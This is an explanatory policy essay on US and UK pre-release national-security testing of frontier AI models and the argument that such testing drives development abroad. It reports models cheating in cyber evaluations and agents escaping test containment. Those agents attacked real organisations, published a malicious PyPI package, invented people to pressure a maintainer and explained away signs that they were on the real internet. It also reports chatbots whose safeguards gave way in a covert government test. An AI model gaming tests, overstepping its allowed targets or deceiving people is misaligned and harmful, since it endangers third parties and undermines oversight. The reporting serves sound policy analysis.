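# National-security testing of frontier AI and the risk of driving development to other countries

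## What governments test in an AI model before release

In national-security testing of AI, a government measures how much a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, make a weapon or do similar harm, and how well the model's protections stop people who try to use it that way. The United States and Britain both do this testing, largely under voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models. They mainly test frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

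A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Whoever has the file can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In the summer of 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion of them, and it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the release let outsiders run the model on their own machines.

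Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for signs of misuse. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so they work only while the model stays there. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them, and can often train away the refusals too.

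### From training to public release

Development, limited release and public release are separate stages, though arguments about testing often treat making and releasing a model as one event. During development, the company trains the model and tries it out in-house. In a limited release, a few chosen organisations get it first. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Anthropic let about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. When the company launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only approved partners got access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Public release opens the model to everyone. For an open-weight model, this stage can have two steps. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

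Pre-release testing takes place after training ends and before outside users get the model. A government that asks for two weeks to test it delays sales and public use, but the company can still train its next model and use the finished one in its own research. A cap on training would be a separate measure with different drawbacks.

Governments also test models that are already publicly available. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 in the week after its launch.

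### Capability and safeguards

A capability test measures the most that a model can do, and a safeguards test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help out of it. A more capable model doesn't necessarily give dangerous help more readily, since it may reliably refuse requests that a mediocre model would answer.

The chemistry test DualChem measures both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, built it with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about realistic laboratory work that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half of the dual-use questions right; the best got about 67%. Even models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use answered it in most cases, and their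 refusals did not track the balance of risk and benefit. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them would score better than it should.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests a model's safeguards by timing how long its staff take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. The staff still found some way to bypass every system's safeguards. The time also depends on who is attacking, so it is a rough guide to how long a patient criminal group would need.

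Governments test cyber capability with both short and long exercises. The short ones are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that even the expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore builds cyber ranges for the long exercises, which are simulated networks with a route of attack running through them.

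UK AISI and CAISI, the American centre, for example, jointly tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They gave the model initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials, moving between machines and, finally, removing data. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model worked on its own and had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes).

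Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and in earlier testing the best of them finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. These averages need careful interpretation because the later steps, as TechInformed notes, take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

The one success in ten came on a network with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that the designers had put there on purpose. UK AISI / CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when somebody directs it to and gives it access. However, the token limit may have caused the test to understate what the model can do. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more might get further than the testers did.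 In July 2026, UK AISI also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to read how a model earned its score before trusting it.

Running these tests is itself risky. In 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during what UK AISI described as a routine cyber evaluation. The institute has since changed the security of its test environment.

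### Why testers want the safeguards off, and why some work is secret

A model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same score as a model that cannot write one. To tell them apart, testers need a version that does not refuse. Developers frequently supply one with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers disabled the system-level safeguards of the closed American models for this reason, so the figure of 28.5 steps comes from versions that the public cannot use.

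Security officials care about a model's maximum capability because its safeguards can fail. Someone may find a jailbreak or steal the weights, or another company may release an equally capable model with weaker protections. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during testing.

Secrecy also has a practical basis. An examiner must know the correct answer to judge a model's advice about a weapon, and some of those answers are classified. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state testers have a unique ability to bring national-security information into their evaluations. Detailed results can be as sensitive as the questions, since they would show an attacker which model to use for which task. The American agreements of May 2026 accordingly allow for testing in classified environments, and Executive Order 14409 on frontier models classifies even the level of cyber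 ability at which the order applies to a model.

### The testers

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's newest name. CAISI also coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies. Specialists from across government can join its evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

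One of those intelligence agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government systems. Most of what the public knows about its dealings with AI models comes from the press. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) relayed American media reports that the agency had obtained Mythos and was running tests with it. The Daily Signal, citing the news site Axios, wrote that the NSA was using the model. Both may be true, because an agency whose work includes breaking into computers has reason to use such a model as well as study it.

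UK AISI dates from 2023 and is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Britain has no major AI developer of its own, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes, so despite its funding, UK AISI relies on foreign companies' agreement to provide models before deployment.

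### How CAISI came to test models

The United States began by requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training and report the results of their own safety tests. President Joe Biden imposed these requirements on 30 October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which drew on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order did not require developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

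The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, in November 2023. The institute tested models with their developers' consent. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. By the end of that year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested two models before deployment, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

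President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Expansión reported that he saw the Biden-era rules as a threat to American competitiveness against China. The repeal ended the duty to report test results but did not close the institute.

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its job somewhat. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, described a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The department told the centre to act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", according to a list of tasks reproduced by SSTI, an American technology-policy organisation. The centre's current mission also includes assessing foreign AI systems, including any hidden "backdoors", and guarding American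 technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, so its job covers competitiveness as well as security.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluation before public release, assessment afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST does not break down that figure, so it does not show how many models were tested before release.

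Within a week the Commerce Department's web page about the agreements had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link produced an error message on 11 May and later led to CAISI's site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* repeats Reuters' account. The missing page is poor evidence that the agreements had ended. NIST's website still carries the full announcement under its original date, and NIST also sent out the opening in an email bulletin.

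The centre has been less stable since the announcement. Chris Fall, its director at the time, had taken over after a predecessor lost the post within days of being hired, and Fall left after a few months. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and that the director of its parent institute was filling in.

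Supporters of testing before release argue that a government should know what a model can do to its networks and citizens before the public can use it. Opponents argue that oversight slows development in the country that imposes it, and that other countries, especially China, will then develop the same capabilities where American testers cannot examine them.

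## The case for testing before release

The security argument for pre-release testing rests on five claims. Some models can do serious harm. A developer can't fully take back a release. Governments know things about weapons and hostile states that developers don't. Developers profit when their models pass, so they shouldn't be the only ones judging the results. And a few weeks of restricted access give the people who maintain important software time to fix it. It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

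### What Mythos could do

Much of the 2026 argument began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and said it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

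One of the flaws the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which automated tools had missed despite running the faulty line of code five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers have patched all three. Anthropic concluded that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

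Those findings come from the model's own developer, but UK AISI, an outside body, also tested Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On a 32-step network attack later used to test Kimi K3, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

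The institute's conclusion, like its later one about Kimi K3, covered only small, weakly protected networks that an attacker has already entered. This claim is more modest than Anthropic's but still serious. Anthropic lists hospitals and schools among the victims of existing cyberattacks, and some of them may well have such networks.

### Models that broke into real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Britain's testers reported a similar incident of their own.

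OpenAI's case involved the most skill. The company was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models got online through a flaw in another vendor's software. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to get secret information that would help them in the evaluation. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the models ran code on 41 parts of the platform's live data-processing system and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious.

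The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three intrusions, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that builds cyber tests, had left the connection open.

Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the attack.

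Meta's case had the same cause as Anthropic's. Irregular said the model had not escaped from its test environment or done anything sophisticated (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

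Some security specialists think these stories sound more alarming than they are. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that OpenAI's breach had more to do with poor containment than with a new kind of attacker, and that the outcome still depends on long-established security basics. Analysts in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosures were partly marketing and noted that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting.

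McKerchar's point fits the Anthropic and Meta cases well, because the test environments were left open and Claude mostly used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because its models found and used a previously unknown flaw to get out. Even when a testing error is to blame, the model still has the ability, and anyone who stole the weights could run it without safeguards and give it internet access on purpose.

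The incidents count against careless testing, including by governments. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that this time a government body had "accidentally attacked" outsiders. UK AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had been slow to reconsider as models improved. More government testing means more places where capable models run with their protections off, and each needs security that matches the risk.

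### The covert test of four chatbots

Officials also worry about harms other than hacking. In March 2026 the Republican congressman August Pfluger warned in a letter to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that new AI systems "could fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools.

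The GAO responded to Hassan with a covert test and published the results on 18 November as GAO-27-108814. In spring 2026, its investigators tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario of mass killing with a bomb and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four platforms led to refusals, deleted information or suspended accounts, but all four still gave usable information in less than 12 hours of testing.

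The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts the GAO consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date on which the expected event wasn't taking place, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

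The test did not measure how much the chatbots helped. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, and no comparison group tried the same task with an ordinary search engine. Anthropic objected that the GAO therefore had no measure of "uplift", the advantage a tool gives someone over what they could manage without it. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or to rank the four products.

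The test is better evidence about safeguards. Kevin Walsh of the GAO said that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". The safeguards failed four times out of four, which supports his claim, at least when the user is patient and knows what to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements with the American government, but these evidently don't keep a product with weak safeguards off the market. How much that matters depends on the other defences against such attacks, most of which are unfinished, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

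### Why a later test is worth less

A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add filters, suspend customers or switch the model off, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model. Harm can also happen quickly. PyPI's security systems took roughly an hour to remove the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. By then, one of the 15 systems that ran the package had exposed a security company's credentials, and the model had used them to get further into that company's infrastructure.

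Once a model's weights are public, neither its developer nor anyone else can withdraw it. Yet in August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that its voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the security argument for testing before release. Governments can still test an open-weight model after its release, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3, but by then a bad result can only serve as a warning.

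### What a government adds

Developers already test their own models, but supporters of government testing argue that the state can contribute more, partly because it has secret knowledge. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark for cyber ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's treatment of AI with that of sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. It also says that early access may help agencies spot vulnerabilities and ways the models could be abused sooner.

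Outsiders can't easily judge how much this secret knowledge improves a test. The case for it is strongest for weapons, where some of the correct answers are classified. For hacking, the advantage that stands out in the public record is repeated use of the same tests. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's account of the episode, points out that UK AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023 and could therefore compare Mythos with earlier systems on equal terms. But the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

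Outside testing also helps guard against companies misrepresenting how dangerous their models are. Stephenson Harwood reports that governments wanted independent verification of what Mythos could do. People usually worry that a company will play down a danger, because a bad result delays sales, but a company can also gain from exaggerating one, since a model that sounds too powerful to release also sounds worth buying.

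Anthropic's handling of its own incidents shows why testing before release matters even when a company is trying to be open. On 30 July it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a closer look, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their task. It regretted having made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

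Anthropic had also missed a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across it while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it looked again because it was preparing for an outside reviewer.

METR isn't a government body, though. A developer's conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check its work, but a private auditor could do that. Only the need for classified knowledge is a reason for the government in particular to do it. The leading developers have accepted the general case for outside checks. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House under which companies should have an independent outside evaluator check their safety controls. Infosecurity Magazine notes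 that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

### Time for defenders

Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to let defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a model comparable to Mythos Preview. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. JPMorganChase's participation suggests that at least one large bank saw value in early access, although the credits also made joining a cheap way to try a powerful product.

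The patches to OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux show that the approach can work, but it is slow. When Anthropic announced the project, it was still withholding details of many other flaws because nobody had fixed them yet, and it said that defending the world's software might take years. A wait of a few weeks can be long enough to fix some of the worst flaws but not thousands of them, and a patch protects only those who install it.

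Software makers get this time from a staged release, which Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview, not from a government test in itself. The Congressional Research Service explains that Executive Order 14409 gives the government a 30-day window to examine a new model before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. During that window, the partners benefit only if officials share what they find. The order sets up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for it.

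### Repairs after government tests

UK AISI's discovery in July contributed to changes at Anthropic. The company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August in response to both the institute's incident and its own. By September it had added pre-release tests for the behaviour that had gone wrong, introduced closer monitoring and set conditions for outside testers who run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

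The repair is only partial. Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The company could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning in its training. When it published these figures, it had not yet analysed the transcripts from UK AISI's incident.

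In response to the GAO's findings, all four companies said that their products had improved since the test. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. But OpenAI ran that check itself, as Anthropic did with its own models. A second government test would provide better evidence that the fixes work.

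### What a test can miss

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a UK AISI exercise that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute cautioned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network and the result therefore showed little about its skill with industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the exercise in three of ten attempts.

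Behaviour is harder still to test. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models would act as recklessly as they did. The company had not tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. The new tests fill that gap, but their results are hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the tests. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

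Executive Order 14409 has a further gap, because it selects models by their cyber ability. A model's ability to help someone build a bomb or make a pathogen would not count towards its threshold. The order also has no measure for a model's willingness to cause harm while pursuing a task, which is what troubled Anthropic about Mythos 5. CAISI does evaluate biological and chemical risks under separate agreements with developers, but those agreements are voluntary, as is the review under the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the time allowed is too short. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has said she will look into requiring more rigorous testing.

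## The case that testing gives the lead to other countries

President Trump planned to sign an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026, in front of executives from the leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, Frazier and Rozenshtein write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues of Reuters. He thought the order "could've been a blocker", Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (2026).

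The draft order would have let developers choose whether to show their most advanced models to security agencies before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI until March, called the president that morning. According to Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, he argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review before release would slow innovation and harm the United States in its race with China.

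Sacks also feared de facto licensing, in which no law requires government consent but developers in practice wait for it, and he thought a later administration could easily make the review compulsory. Kahn describes these worries in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). They had some basis, because a week earlier Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, though the White House chief of staff had publicly rebuked him. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the order too. Musk denied it and said he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign.

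### The argument in full

People who argue this way usually share the security officials' goal. They think the country is safest when it is ahead, and that testing puts its position at risk. The argument has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI decides which countries have the most economic and military power.
2. Government testing delays developers, or deters them from building and releasing models.
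3. Developers in rival countries do not carry the same burden.
4. A country that loses its lead will find it hard to regain.

The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that whoever "has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (Center for a New American Security, *America's AI Action Plan*, annotated text, 2025). In the preamble, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*). At the launch, Sacks called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025).

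An "ecosystem" presumably includes chips, data centres, applications and customers as well as models. A country could have the most capable model and still lose customers, so it matters which kind of lead it might lose because of testing.

Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who support testing and favoured the May draft, accept that a company that takes part in a long review releases its model later than one that doesn't. They also doubt that CAISI has enough staff to keep up, and cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in one three-month period. Testing might also deter developers. Freifeld and colleagues report a fear in the industry that companies would change how their models perform to satisfy security concerns.

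A Chinese developer doesn't have to wait for the NSA, but the premise about rivals also requires that a rival's own government doesn't slow it down by a similar amount. Trump did not address that in his remarks in May.

A lost lead may be hard to regain, partly because a business that has built its software around one supplier's model has reasons of habit and cost to stay with it. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents) warns that rivals could make American allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". A developer can also use its best model to help build the next one, which may let the leader pull further ahead.

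The argument assumes that the American lead is easy to lose and that a Chinese lead would be hard to overturn. Semafor, reporting on the May dispute, described the American lead as "tenuous" and China as playing catch-up. If a country can come from behind to threaten the leader, the United States could presumably do so too, so anyone making the argument has to explain why a Chinese lead would be more secure.

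Even if all four premises are true, the argument fails unless the harm from delay is greater than the security gained from testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that someone could sincerely believe it is, though they judge testing worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Sacks's point that companies already cooperate supports the argument, because a formal review would then add little security. But it also weakens his claim about delay, since formalizing an existing practice shouldn't add much delay either. The argument then depends mostly on the fear of licensing.

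### Four routes of displacement

Displacement means the growth of AI capability or use in other countries because of oversight at home. It could happen in at least four ways, each of which depends on different conditions.

Testing could let a foreign rival overtake American developers. Suppose an American company finishes a model in March and holds it for testing until June, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable one in May. Trump's remark about "that lead" suggests this scenario. It can happen only if testing slows American developers, Chinese developers face no similar delay, and the delay is longer than the lead. For the damage to last, the lead must also be hard to regain.

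**Developers move their work.** A start-up might train its next model in the Gulf to avoid American testing. The country it moves to need not be a rival. Testing must be burdensome enough to justify the move, and the new location must have chips, electricity and skilled staff as well as lighter rules. Above all, the testing rule must depend on where the company does its work. If a government tests every model sold in its market, a developer that sells there can't avoid testing by training abroad.

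According to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vice President Vance told the summit in February 2025 that the "open regulatory environment" in the United States had encouraged huge investment there. He expected the country to receive over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028. Light regulation may have helped, but so may American capital markets, universities and chip designers, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed. Vance also said that some smaller firms had responded to the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, by blocking European users. This is poor evidence that regulation makes firms relocate, because those firms gave up a market but didn't move their laboratories.

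**Customers turn to foreign models.** A bank in Jakarta that can't get a restricted American model might download Kimi K3. The Chinese model only has to be good enough, and this could happen even if American development doesn't slow down. The Action Plan warns that if the United States fails to meet foreign demand, countries will "turn to our rivals". But that passage is about exports in general, and the plan does not cite testing as a cause.

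Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, said in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use. Trump had repealed Biden's reporting rules six months earlier, so testing probably doesn't explain that lead. Wide use of Chinese models also doesn't show that China has overtaken the United States at the frontier. Kimi K3, for example, did much worse than the best American models in the joint cyber tests.

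**Foreign governments build their own AI models.** A European government that fears Washington could cut off a model its hospitals rely on might pay for a domestic one. It would be acting out of distrust, so a testing delay of a few weeks hardly matters. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described anxiety in foreign capitals about dependence on American cloud companies, and a worry that Washington would use its economic leverage in the digital world as it had in trade. He saw a tension between calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Testing gives an ally little new reason to worry if it ends in general release, but more if American officials choose who gets the model. If the ally builds its own, China may gain nothing.

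### Who makes the argument

Vance made the most prominent version of this argument at the Paris summit, where he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. He also said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the speech for its commitment to "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch a technology without prior approval.

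Some objections from this side concern government power rather than China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes R Street's Adam Thierer, who called the voluntary nature of the June order a "continuing fiction" and feared that officials would extend their control to models' output. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that the NSA's director could use it against companies in dispute with the government.

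Investors and developers also have commercial reasons to oppose delay. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology companies, and Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced models. Freifeld and colleagues report that industry advocates feared for profits if the order slowed new releases. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but a company losing sales because of a delay matters less than the country losing its lead.

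Developers of open-weight models are also concerned that an unfavourable review could end a release altogether, because they can't withdraw weights once they have published them. The Action Plan credits open-weight models with "geostrategic value", because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and leaves the decision to release them to the developer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which publishes such models, has dismissed AI risks as overblown. His praise for Trump opens the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of endorsements that also includes one from the AI Innovation Association. However, the plan recommends testing, so praise for it isn't evidence of opposition to testing.

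### Which safeguards the argument would rule out

If every delay helps China, that is a reason to oppose a company's own safety tests and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, as well as government testing. People who put competition first don't generally take the argument that far.

The Action Plan asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers. It argues that because the United States is ahead, the dangers in American models probably show what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, a leading country has more to learn from testing than one that is behind.

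The plan also accepts compulsory safeguards elsewhere. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcement because voluntary promises aren't enough. It also supports strong export controls on sensitive technology, even though these cost American companies sales and foreign suppliers could fill the gap, which is another form of displacement. The plan would keep the controls and press allies to adopt the same ones and "not backfill". A supporter of testing could ask why the same approach wouldn't work for AI models.

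The administration opposes compulsory or broad rules. The White House science office said in June that it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Sacks said the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to a routine update such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Both statements appear in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative website NewsBusters.

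Narrower testing means fewer reviews and so fewer delays. The effect of making testing compulsory is less obvious. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, Sacks wrote in September 2026 that he would support a company that chose to slow down because its unreleased models frightened it, but that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A month's delay sets a company back by a month whether the delay is voluntary or required. The best defence of Sacks's position is that a voluntary pause delays one company while its American competitors continue, whereas a rule delays them all. He also accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer ones, an objection that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

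Testing could even help the country stay ahead. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies may hesitate to adopt new models if they can't tell whether the models are safe to use, and that a serious AI-enabled attack could push an unprepared White House to impose much harsher rules.

### Waiting to release a model and limiting its training

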